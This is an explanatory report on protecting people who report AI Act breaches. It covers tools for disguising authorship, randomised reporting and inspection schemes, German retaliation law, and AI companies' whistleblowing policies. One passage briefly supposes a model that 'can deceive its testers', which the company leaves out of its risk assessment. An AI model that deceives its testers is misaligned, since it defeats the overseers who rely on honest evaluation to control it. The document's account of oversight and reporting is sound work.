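Staufer and colleagues built a tool for whistleblowers that removes risky words and then uses a language model to rephrase the rest. The user marks which details are dangerous, because the danger can depend on facts a program cannot determine, such as how many people attended a meeting.

One paper tested a tool that rewrites text to disguise its author's style, using 130 film reviews by each of 62 authors. A standard program for recognising authors attributed 98.81% of the original reviews correctly, and 31.22% after the strongest rewriting. Chance would be under 2%. The tool's gentlest setting kept the most meaning, scoring 0.73 on a scale where an unchanged text scores 1. The paper's abstract gives the 31% and the 73% in one sentence, but no single setting achieved both, so a whistleblower has to choose between disguising their style more and preserving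 more of their meaning.

Staufer and colleagues also ran the tool on 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It removed 93% of the indirect clues to the applicants' identity but only 53% of the direct ones, such as names and case numbers. It also added dates that were not in the original to a fifth of the texts, and new article numbers to more than two fifths. In a real whistleblower's testimony about a tax case, it changed the office that had dropped the charges to "proper noun" and the witness's grey hairs to "grey body covering". The engineer could not send a report with errors like these. If the tool changed the date of the twelfth test, officials would look for a test that did not exist, and the company could call her a liar.

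The tool used small models that are now well out of date. A current model would write far better prose and would probably invent less, though she would still have to check every figure. Zhang and Zhang found a more targeted method, which uses the agent's explanation of how it recognised an author to guide the rewriting. They report that this made authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning.

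Better rewriting does not stop a report's content from identifying its author. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that a commercial Microsoft tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical texts. Such tools delete names but leave the facts that narrow the search to the sixteen people who opened the log. The whistleblower cannot remove the twelfth test, because it is the subject of her report.

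### Plausible deniability

Economists have proposed a remedy that makes the record of a complaint weak evidence that anyone complained, rather than trying to hide the author. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel adapted it to whistleblowing in 2019 from randomised response, a survey method of the 1960s.

Suppose a company asks 100 workers whether their manager has threatened them. Ten say yes, and the computer records every yes. Of the 90 who say no, the computer picks a fifth at random and records them as yes too. The record then contains 28 complaints, of which 10 are real. A manager who obtains the list cannot tell which are real, and any worker on it can say that the computer put her there. The chance that a worker on the list really complained is 10 in 28, or about 36%.

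The company can still work out how common threats are. If a share *t* of the workers really complains, the recorded share is *t* + 0.2(1 − *t*). Setting this equal to 0.28 gives *t* = 0.1, the true figure. With only 100 workers, the number of random picks by the computer would vary around 18, so the estimate would be less exact, but it improves as the survey grows.

Laura Boudreau, Chassang and two co-authors tried the method in telephone surveys of workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. Workers reported physical and sexual harassment far more often when the survey randomly recorded some answers as complaints than when they were asked directly. The method depends on workers understanding and believing the explanation, since otherwise they have no reason to answer differently.

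Randomised response, which changes some answers at random to protect the people who give them, suits a yes-or-no question put to many people. The engineer's report is a detailed account from one person. A computer can change a no to a yes, but it cannot invent a convincing log of a test that nobody ran, and if it could, the AI Office would be investigating companies over false evidence. Estimating the true share of yes answers also requires many responses, and she has sent one. An authority could use the method to find out where to look, for example by asking all the testers at a company whether they know of a result missing from its documentation. It would then need someone to come forward with the details.

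An investigation can itself expose the person who prompted it, because the company sees the inspectors arrive even though it never sees the report. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) address this by randomizing the regulator's response instead of the report. If the regulator sometimes inspects companies at random, an inspection no longer proves that anyone reported.

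The number δ (delta) measures the protection. For any method the company uses to detect a report from the pattern of inspections, the rate of correct alarms can exceed the rate of false alarms by at most δ. If δ is 0.1 and a manager thinks a certain employee is as likely to have reported as not, watching every inspection raises the manager's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to at most 55%.

Richter and Kusner prove that the obvious way to achieve this, following the reports some of the time and otherwise choosing a company at random, hardly works. With ten companies, purely random inspections miss the company with the most reports 90% of the time. At a δ of 0.1, the mixed method still misses it at least 80% of the time. Their own method adds random noise to the number of reports about each company since its last inspection, then inspects the company with the highest noisy total. When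 one company has many more reports than the others, the noise seldom changes the choice.

This method is of little use to a lone reporter. At a δ of 0.1, Richter and Kusner's formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about four reports, even for a single inspection, so one report from Dublin would barely affect whom the AI Office inspects. This is unavoidable, because if one report reliably triggered an inspection, the inspection would reveal that someone had reported. The method suits a regulator that receives dozens of reports about each company. Richter and Kusner have tested it only in simulations, and they warn that it does not protect against leaked access logs or an inspection with too narrow a scope. Inspectors who asked only about the twelfth test would reveal that someone had reported it, even if they arrived at random.

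The AI Office can get some of the benefit with less effort by sending its broad questions to providers on a regular schedule, so that companies expect them whether or not there has been a tip.

### What officials can do and what only the reporter can do

| Route | What the AI Office can do | What only the reporter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Few people know the fact | Ask broad questions, and ask several companies | Leave out details officials don't need, and say which ones point to her |
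| Access logs | Avoid revealing which files it has seen | Send files she opens in her normal work, and not go looking for more |
| Marked copies | Never quote or show her copy | Describe a document, or say where the original is |
| File properties | Remove them before colleagues see the file | Remove them before uploading |
| Work devices | Warn people before they start typing | Use her own device and connection |
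| Writing style | Circulate a summary in an official's words | Write short, plain sentences and check any rewriting |

Some of this advice has drawbacks. If a whistleblower describes a document instead of attaching it, officials have less to check and may not open a case on her word alone. Removing file properties can also destroy evidence of when the document was written, so the AI Office should store the original securely and circulate a copy with the properties removed.

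An engineer at an AI company would naturally ask an AI assistant to rewrite her report, but the assistant may be her employer's product, and anything she types into it goes to the employer's servers. Other whistleblowers do not face this risk. A model that runs entirely on her own computer avoids it. Staufer and colleagues designed their tool to work offline for a similar reason.

She may not be able to judge alone which details are safe. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes a nonprofit, Psst.org, where insiders can deposit information and get help before they decide whether to become whistleblowers. A lawyer could also read the draft. Either would also know her secret, but an outsider may spot a revealing phrase, such as "after our group meeting", that she no longer notices.

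She can also share information gradually through the inbox, whereas a letter would have to include every detail officials might need. She can begin with the kind of test that is missing and roughly when it took place, and keep the log until someone asks for it. She can then ask what they plan to do with it.

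## Protection against retaliation since August 2026

Suppose the engineer works in the company's Munich office instead of Dublin, and the company works out that she reported the missing test. It is easier to tell what would happen to her in Germany than in Ireland, because Germany has amended its whistleblower law to name the AI Act and its labour courts have already decided several retaliation claims.

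The German whistleblower act took effect on 2 July 2023. It protects people who report breaches in the many legal fields listed in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz für einen besseren Schutz hinweisgebender Personen* (2023). Parliament later added breaches of the AI Act to the list. According to the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the change took effect on 29 July 2026, four days before the Directive began to cover such breaches.

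### From the dismissal to the labour court

The engineer meets the Directive's three conditions for protection. She had reasonable grounds to believe what she reported, because her team ran the test and she read the file. An incomplete file is a breach within the Directive's scope. She used a permitted route, because Section 33 of the German act, like Article 6(4) of the Directive, covers reports to EU bodies. Reporting anonymously does not count against her.

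The company dismisses her in January 2027. A retaliatory dismissal is void, but German law treats it as valid from the start unless she sues within three weeks.

In court, a whistleblower has to show that she made a report and suffered a disadvantage at work, and claim that the report led to the disadvantage. Under Section 36, the judges then presume retaliation, and the company has to prove otherwise. If she kept her password, she can prove that she reported by logging in to the inbox and printing her exchange with the officials. If she didn't keep it, she has to hope that the AI Office can confirm which report was hers.

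Under the German act, the company can rebut the presumption by proving either that it had sufficiently justified grounds or that the dismissal was not based on the report. The Directive mentions only justified grounds. Suppose the company shows that her manager wanted her gone because she kept arguing in meetings that the twelfth test belonged in the file. That is a bad reason, but the company could say that the dismissal was unrelated to her message to Brussels. She would then have to rely on ordinary dismissal law.

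Ordinary German dismissal law already protects employees fairly well. Once an employee has worked for over six months at a company with more than ten people, the employer has to prove a good reason for dismissing her. The presumption therefore matters most in the first six months, and for decisions such as a refused promotion or a smaller bonus, which employers seldom have to justify.

German courts have so far read the act narrowly. The law firm Heuking describes two cases in *LAG Lower Saxony Dismisses Damages Claims of Two Whistleblowers* (2026). In the first, the labour court in Hamm held in 2024 that the act did not protect someone who had raised allegations in a personnel meeting instead of using a reporting channel. It added that the burden of proof does not shift merely because a sanction follows a report.

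The second case reportedly concerns Volkswagen. Two senior managers said the company had passed them over for promotion after they reported compliance violations, and each claimed about €4 million. According to Whistleblowing Monitor, their reports concerned carcinogenic substances and incomplete documentation. In May 2026 the higher labour court of Lower Saxony dismissed their claims. They had reported before the act took effect, and only to their superiors, as their contracts required, not to the internal reporting office. The court also found they had not sufficiently shown retaliation or a link to any loss. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Labour Court.

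These rulings disadvantage anyone whose job is to find problems. If a safety engineer tells her manager about failed tests every week, none of those conversations is a protected report under the Lower Saxony court's reasoning. Her message to the AI Office is a protected report, but the whistleblower act might not help her if the company dismissed her for what she told her manager before she wrote it.

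### Waiting for a judgment

The case could take months in the first court, and years if the company appeals. The Directive requires member states to offer interim relief, a temporary court order that protects the reporter until the judgment, but leaves the details to national law. The German act has no such procedure of its own. Under general labour law, she can usually insist on returning to work only after winning in the first court, or earlier if the works council formally objected to her dismissal.

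She would be better protected in Ireland, where a worker can ask the Circuit Court for interim relief within 21 days of the dismissal, and the court can order the employer to keep paying her until the case ends. NEIWA (2026), the network of European whistleblowing authorities, calls the lack of effective interim measures, such as the power to suspend a dismissal immediately, a major gap.

If she wins, her job continues as if the company had never dismissed her, and it owes her the missing salary. Section 37 also lets her claim damages from whoever caused the harm. This could include a parent company in California that cancelled her shares, though collecting the money there might be difficult. The section gives nobody a right to be hired or promoted, so an applicant rejected in retaliation can get only money. It also does not provide compensation for distress, which German courts generally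 award only where a statute allows it. In the labour court of first instance, each side pays its own lawyer, whoever wins.

### Secrecy, trade secrets and the power company

The company may also sue her for sending the log to Brussels. Section 35, like the Directive, protects her if she had reason to think the log was necessary to reveal the breach.

The act's separate rule on trade secrets, Section 6, is less well drafted for her case. It allows people to give a trade secret to a "competent reporting office", meaning a company's internal office or a German authority. The company could argue that the AI Office is neither. That argument should fail, because Section 33 extends Section 35 to people who report to EU bodies, and under the Directive a qualifying report counts as lawful even if it contains trade secrets.

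Like the Directive, the act does not excuse a crime committed to get the evidence. The engineer is safe because she opened the log in the course of her work. If she had secretly recorded the meeting at which the head of testing dropped the test, she would probably have broken German criminal law. NEIWA reports legal uncertainty about whether whistleblowers can be prosecuted for making such recordings when they needed them as proof. Section 38 also makes people liable for damage they cause by reporting false information, either intentionally or through gross negligence, so she has to be careful about facts she has not checked.

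The twelfth test, which was about breaking into a power company's network, raises another difficulty. Section 5 excludes a report from the act altogether if it contains information that concerns national security or the state's essential security interests, and it gives critical infrastructure as an example. If the log describes weaknesses in the network of a real German utility, her company's lawyers could argue that the act does not protect her at all. That argument is much weaker if her team used a simulated network.

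A court should read the exclusion narrowly, because the Directive leaves national security to the member states but does not exclude everything about infrastructure. Koivula and Koch note that EU case law interprets the related exception for defence procurement strictly. Still, she can avoid the dispute by reporting that the model helped a novice and leaving out the utility's name and the flaws it found. The AI Office can ask the company for those details.

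### Going to the press after silence from Brussels

The AI Office must give the engineer feedback by 5 January 2027. If she hears nothing by then, she may want to talk to a journalist, which the Directive allows when an authority has not acted in time. But Section 32 of the German act requires her to have first reported through the act's own external channels, which do not include the AI Office.

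She could reply that Article 6(4) treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority, so a German court has to treat the AI Office's silence like a German authority's. That is probably right, but she could lose her job if the court disagreed. It would be safer to also report to the external reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice, which takes reports that no other German office is responsible for. If that office takes no suitable action before its own deadline for feedback, she clearly meets the condition. The drawback is that more people would learn what she knows.

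Besides the exceptions for an urgent public danger and a risk of retaliation, Section 32 lets an insider go public without waiting if she has reason to think that someone could destroy the evidence or that the authority is colluding with the company. An engineer who knows that colleagues are deleting test records might qualify under the evidence exception, but she would need something to show a judge later, such as a message ordering the deletion. Publishing false information is forbidden, and anyone who does so knowingly can be fined.

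### Where national law does not name the AI Act

Germany added the AI Act to its list just in time. In a country with a similar list that has not been amended this way, an employer could argue that national law protects only people who report listed breaches. The Directive would not settle the matter, because it is addressed to the member states, and the Court of Justice has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private employer.

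Article 87 may fill the gap, because it is part of a regulation, and regulations bind everyone directly. The employer would answer that Article 87 only extends the Directive to AI, so like the Directive it binds only member states. The way the EU legislated gives this argument some support. When the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act, it also amended the Whistleblower Directive. The AI Act amended three other directives, but not the Whistleblower Directive.

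The engineer has the better argument, though no court seems to have ruled on it. Every member state now bans retaliation by employers. Only an entry in a list of breaches is missing, and a directly applicable rule can supply it without creating a new kind of duty. National judges must also interpret their own law in line with EU law as far as its wording allows. If a court still ruled against her, she could sue the state for failing to protect her, but that would not adequately replace her salary.

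The German government's view is ambiguous. In the bill that contained the amendment, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it told parliament that the law would create no new obligations for businesses because these came directly from the AI Act. Read literally, this means that Article 87 would have bound employers even without the amendment. But the passage is about the costs of the whole bill and probably was not written with whistleblowers in mind, and the amendment would have been unnecessary if Article 87 were enough.

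Many countries avoid the problem because their laws do not depend on a list. The Irish act covers a failure to comply with almost any legal obligation, and the French one covers any violation of EU law. An engineer in Dublin or Paris can therefore rely on national law even if it does not mention AI. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had no designated authority for reports about AI, so someone there who preferred a national authority to the AI Office would have had to go to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, a general office for whistleblowers.

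Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 did not change Article 87. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a reference page on the amendments. The duty to document tests of a general-purpose model therefore still applies. The two bans that the regulation added should be covered in Germany too, because the entry in the whistleblower act refers to the AI Act without specifying the June 2024 version, unlike the new German provisions on fines.

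Someone who reports a breach of a postponed duty may still be protected if she reasonably believed that the duty already applied. That belief is plausible in the autumn of 2026, because much of the guidance online still gives the old dates, but it will become less plausible over time.

### Reports made before August 2026

The AI Office's inbox was open for eight months before the Directive covered the AI Act. An engineer who used it in March 2026 may only now face retaliation, so the protections she had then still matter.

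AIWI argues that the Directive covered her from the start. The Directive has always applied to product safety, and AIWI considers the AI Act a product safety law. The Act does resemble one, since makers of high-risk systems must assess whether their product conforms to the rules and put a CE mark on it, as makers of toys and lifts do. The Commission was more cautious and, according to eucrim, said only that some reports might already qualify because they also concerned an area such as product safety.

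The Commission's position fits the Directive better. The Directive protects reports about breaches of the laws listed in its Annex, not reports about product safety in general. In a 2019 note on the final compromise, the Council of the European Union called that list exhaustive, and the AI Act is not on it. Article 87 would also have added little if the Directive had already covered the AI Act.

AIWI's argument works better under German law, because the German act has no annex. The act covers breaches of any directly applicable EU law "with requirements on product safety and conformity". A recruitment system or a medical device that uses AI fits this wording fairly easily. But the missing test concerns a general-purpose model, which is harder to call a product because the AI Act treats models as components of AI systems. The company would also argue that parliament would not have needed to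 add a separate entry for the AI Act in 2026 if the old wording had covered it.

It is also unsettled whether the date of the report or the date of the retaliation counts. If someone reported in March and the company dismissed her in September, she could argue that the ban on retaliation applied on the day of the dismissal, but the Lower Saxony court looked at the date of the report. Until the Federal Labour Court decides, an engineer who wrote to the AI Office before August would do well to log in and report the breach again. The second report is clearly covered, although the company may say that it acted because of the first.

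### People and dangers that the law leaves out

Many AI companies hire through an American parent, so an engineer in Munich may have a contract under Californian law. The German act should still protect her, because under EU rules on cross-border contracts, an employee keeps the mandatory protection of the country where she usually works, whatever law her contract specifies.

Suppose her colleague in San Francisco ran the test with her and sent her the log so that she could report it. If he worked in Munich, the Directive would protect him as her helper, but it does not protect him if his contract and workplace are both Californian. The AI Office can keep his name confidential, so it is important that she tells the officials about him and does not leave his name in the file.

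Some dangers arise without any rule being broken, and people who report them may have no protection. The Directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of a law while complying with its wording, but that is little help to a researcher who writes only that a model frightens her. She can often strengthen her report by saying what the company should have done about the danger, which for the most capable models includes assessing systemic risks. For example, a report that a model can deceive its testers becomes a report of a possible breach if it adds that the company knew this and left it out of its risk assessment.

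This does not help much with a model that the company uses only internally, because the AI Act's duties mostly begin when a provider places a model on the market. The Act's preamble exempts a provider's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An engineer could argue that a model that writes the code for the company's next chatbot is essential to a product. She would have a harder time arguing this about a model that only helps the research team plan experiments, even if she thought it more dangerous than any model on the market.

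The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Someone who works on a model for an intelligence service therefore has little to report under the Act, and is probably not protected if she reports anyway.

### How the Directive works in practice

The Commission missed the Whistleblower Directive's deadline of 17 December 2025 for evaluating the law. In April 2026 Ida Nowers of the Whistleblowing International Network wrote that the public consultation had just closed and that the report was due by the end of the year (*Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*). The evaluation could lead to amendments, but Nowers writes that campaigners fear the Commission's drive to simplify EU law would weaken the Directive instead of improving it.

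All 27 member states now have a whistleblower law, but none fully complies with the Directive, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice has fined several states, including Germany, for adopting their laws late. By April 2026, the Commission had not challenged any state over the content of its law.

The most systematic comparison is *Raising the Floor* (Devine, Feinstein and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American whistleblower group Government Accountability Project and the Whistleblowing International Network. It scores each country's law against 20 standards of good practice. Nowers reports an average score of 14.2 and a range of 10 to 18. The laws reached 94.4% compliance on who is protected and 90.7% on banning retaliation. Partial compliance apparently counts as half, since 94.4% of 27 countries is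 25.5.

The scores were much worse on what happens after an employer retaliates. Non-compliance was 50% on full compensation and 44.4% on interim relief. The lowest score, 14.8% compliance, was for protecting reports that people make as part of their job, the point on which the Volkswagen managers failed. Devine and colleagues also want to require employers to prove that a sanction was "not linked in any way" to the report. That would rule out much of the Munich company's excuse about the arguments in meetings, at least if a judge saw those arguments and the report as parts of one dispute.

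These scores measure what the laws provide, not how cases end, and some of the standards go further than the Directive. For Transparency International's *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?*, Rebegea and Terracol (2026) studied what happens in practice, using case law and contributions from 19 national experts. They found that reinstatement is rare and that compensation is often slow or capped. Many laws copy the Directive's wording on the burden of proof without ensuring that the burden shifts to the employer. The penalties in Nowers' summary, whether maximum or actual, range from €15 to €1 million, and authorities rarely impose them.

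A third project, VoiceGuard, interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 lawyers, judges, psychologists and other professionals in six countries. They said whistleblowers were seldom simply dismissed and more often faced isolation, rumours and blacklisting, which are harder to prove. In Luxembourg, 60% of respondents felt protected, against 12.5% in the other five countries. Because the study included so few whistleblowers, these percentages may represent only a handful of people. They are a reason to look at Luxembourg more closely, but not yet evidence that its system works.

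The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and civil society, held discussions and ran surveys during visits to five countries. Its report, *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, is more positive, calling the national laws an important step forward that has made the rules clearer and the reporting channels stronger. But the EESC heard the same complaints about slow procedures and fear of retaliation, and it recommends more money and training for the authorities.

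None of these studies is about AI companies, and courts have probably not yet ruled on the first dismissals over AI Act reports. An engineer at a large AI company may be better placed than most whistleblowers, because other companies want her skills and she can afford a lawyer. But she may also have more to lose if most of her pay is in shares.

The studies are least reassuring about the internal reporting channels that the Directive requires companies to have. People interviewed for VoiceGuard said that reports vanished into a "black hole". Worse, according to Devine and colleagues, a company acting in bad faith could use its channel to learn early what evidence exists and who has it, so that it can discredit the reporter before any authority hears of the matter.

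## AI companies' own reporting channels

OpenAI says that in April 2024 it opened the Integrity Line, a hotline for employees to raise concerns anonymously. The next month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Even acknowledging the agreement would break it, according to Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all the company equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

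Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. After the press coverage, OpenAI promised in a memo to former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

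A clause like this can keep people quiet even if the company never uses it, because few will risk their savings to see whether it would. In the EU, an employer could not use the clause against someone who had made a protected report, but could still try to use it against a former employee who criticised the company in an interview.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws deal with illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

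- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let employees raise such concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

In return, the signatories accepted that employees should try the anonymous route first, if an adequate one existed. In July, whistleblowers also complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI's contracts discouraged reports to the authorities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

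### A dismissal with two explanations

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI told her she was dismissed for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised concerns about child safety within weeks of her dismissal, and that OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. No court appears to have decided which account is right.

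Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern, but it is weak evidence of one while the facts are in dispute. It is better evidence that such disputes are hard to settle from outside, because the company has the personnel file and privacy is a good reason not to publish it.

The Whistleblower Directive might not settle such a dispute either. The German rulings suggest that if a safety executive in Munich lost her job after arguing against a product launch in a meeting, her objection would not count as a protected report. The launch also may not have broken any law.

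### Three sets of rules for internal channels

An AI company that operates in both the EU and California may have to follow three sets of rules on internal reporting. The Whistleblower Directive applies through national law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires "large frontier developers" to provide an anonymous internal channel. These are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

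| | Whistleblower Directive | Code of practice, Measure 8.3 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies with 50 or more workers | Providers that signed the safety and security chapter | Large frontier developers |
| What the rules cover | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Systemic risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 |
| Anonymous reports | Each member state decides | No requirement | The company must accept them |
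| Who handles a report | An impartial person or department | No requirement | No set person, but an accused director does not receive the report |
| Updates to the reporter | Receipt within 7 days, feedback within 3 months after that | No requirement | Every month |
| Informing staff | How to report to the authorities | The company's own policy, once a year (an example, not a duty) | Their rights under the law |
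| Retaliation | Forbidden | Its absence is an example of a healthy culture | Forbidden |

As Koivula and Koch note, the Directive requires a company to choose someone impartial to handle reports and to keep the accused person's identity confidential. SB 53 requires neither. The Directive does not guarantee whistleblowers an anonymous channel. Under German law, companies should process anonymous reports but do not have to set up a channel that accepts them.

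Who may run the channel is also disputed. The Directive's 50-worker threshold applies to each legal entity, and the Commission has argued that a subsidiary that meets it needs its own channel. Germany, however, lets a parent company run one channel for the whole group. A report from an engineer in Munich may therefore go to headquarters in San Francisco, even if she thinks she is writing to a local colleague.

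Measure 8.3 is the rule that binds AI companies least, even though it seems to fit them best. It requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists examples of what that means. One example, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) quotes, is "annually informing workers of the Signatory's whistleblower protection policy". Another is not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Because these are examples, a company could leave one out and still argue that its culture was healthy.

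The example about retaliation is still useful because it concerns risks rather than breaches. It could cover a researcher who is frightened by her model but cannot name a rule that it breaks. But the company makes this promise to the Commission, so she probably could not sue over it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment that contains Measure 8.3, but focuses on how a provider should divide responsibility for risks among its staff.

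Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code when it opened for signature in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Meta refused to sign, so the code's examples do not apply to it, but the AI Act and the Directive still do.

SB 53 is the most specific of the three about what a reporter hears back, but it protects the fewest people. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. According to Sayidali and colleagues, "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law protects reports to managers, California's attorney general and federal authorities, but does not mention foreign regulators.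 The engineer's colleague in San Francisco could therefore be protected if he told his manager about the missing test, but SB 53 would not protect him if he told the AI Office.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI (2024) published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, becoming the first large AI company to publish such a policy. In January 2026, it replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page version. The new version lets everyone who works for OpenAI, including contractors, report anonymously through the Integrity Line (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can also go to an outside authority without telling the company first.

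The hotline's web address belongs to Integrity Line, the EQS platform that also hosts the AI Office's inbox, so the engineer would see much the same kind of mailbox whether she wrote to Brussels or to OpenAI. As her employer, though, OpenAI could also look up its access logs, while an official in Brussels would have only her report.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from other concerns. Misconduct includes breaking a law on the safe development or testing of AI. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, investigates it, and normally gives an update within 30 days. In retaliation cases, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

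The second is an "AI safety concern", such as a gap in adversarial testing or a model that behaves unsafely. OpenAI does not treat its review of these concerns as a formal investigation. Its compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI promises to tell the person who raised the concern when the review has ended, but sets no deadline.

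If an engineer at OpenAI discovered a missing test and reported it as a gap in the company's testing, she might get a review with no time limit. If she reported that the company had broken the AI Act by giving the AI Office an incomplete file, she should get an investigation. She therefore has good reason to name the law. In the EU, the Directive's deadlines also apply to a report of a breach, whatever the company calls the report.

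OpenAI advises staff that safety concerns are "often best raised and discussed through normal business channels", such as research and launch meetings. This is sensible advice for getting a technical question answered, but it is risky in Germany, where the courts have refused to treat such conversations as protected reports. An employee who raises a concern this way should also put it in writing through one of the listed channels. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but it is unclear whether an employee could enforce that promise in court.

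Three other passages deserve attention from someone in the EU:

- OpenAI lists its security department among the teams that may lead an investigation. The same team reportedly uses ChatGPT to trace leaks to the press. Nothing suggests that the team has used it on a whistleblower, and OpenAI says that it checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case.
- The policy counts taking documents outside the company's systems as theft, "unless protected by law". An engineer who uploads a test log to the AI Office depends on that exception, so she should send only what she needs to.
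- In its EU appendix, OpenAI suggests that the law may protect someone who goes to the press after reporting "internally and/or to a competent authority" without result. Under the Directive, an internal report alone does not open that route. Someone who followed the appendix and skipped the authority could lose her protection.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI had wholly or partly followed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. AIWI had discussed its criticisms with OpenAI's leadership, which said it was already revising the text. AIWI lists several remaining gaps, including the lack of an appeal, the unclear independence of the compliance team, and the absence of figures on how many people use the channel.

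AIWI also compared OpenAI's policy with SB 53 and found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to the directors, or a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this without writing it down, but an employee who wants to report an executive needs to know beforehand whether that executive will see the report.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral

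Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic will manage the most serious risks from its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX. Other policies, unpublished at the time, cover breaches of the law. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page also mentions an emergency alert system and a forum for suggesting improvements, both for safety matters, but only the NAVEX channel is anonymous by design.

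The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. If a report concerns that officer, it goes to the company's president. A senior recipient can act quickly. But someone who helps run the company is not an obvious choice for the impartial person the Directive requires, so an engineer in the EU should ask who handles reports about breaches of EU law.

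A channel tied to a company's own safety policy also covers less when the company weakens that policy, because employees can no longer report it for breaking a commitment it has dropped. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, criticises Anthropic for weakening its commitment to pause development in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. However, Anthropic has promised to monitor how well its reporting policy works, which AIWI says no other leading AI company had done. AIWI wants it to publish the results.

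Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compared the companies in November 2025. Google's code of conduct covers DeepMind's staff as well as contractors, lists several ways to raise a concern, and forbids retaliation. Google gave the institute more detail in a survey, including its time limits for investigations, but an employee deciding whether to report needs to be able to find those details without asking the company.

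Meta's code of conduct mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the institute could not find online. Meta does publish the address of its hotline, which also runs on Integrity Line. The reviewers for the July 2026 index thought Meta's policy was of reasonable quality, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Enforcing such agreements was the first practice that the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted companies to give up, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both renounced it.

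Mistral, the largest European developer of such models, came last of the nine companies in the index. In December 2025, AIWI listed it among the companies that had published no whistleblowing policy or only fragments of one. French law requires a company of Mistral's size to have an internal reporting channel, so its staff may still have one, but outsiders cannot check whether it is any good without a full published policy.

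For governance and accountability, the index gives Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Mistral an F. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns company structure. Seven experts set the grades and chose their own weights, so the grades are informed opinions, not measurements. Companies also score higher for openness, and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey.

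Drew wrote in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's update could pressure other companies to follow. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI ran a campaign asking the company's employees about internal channels.

### What insiders want

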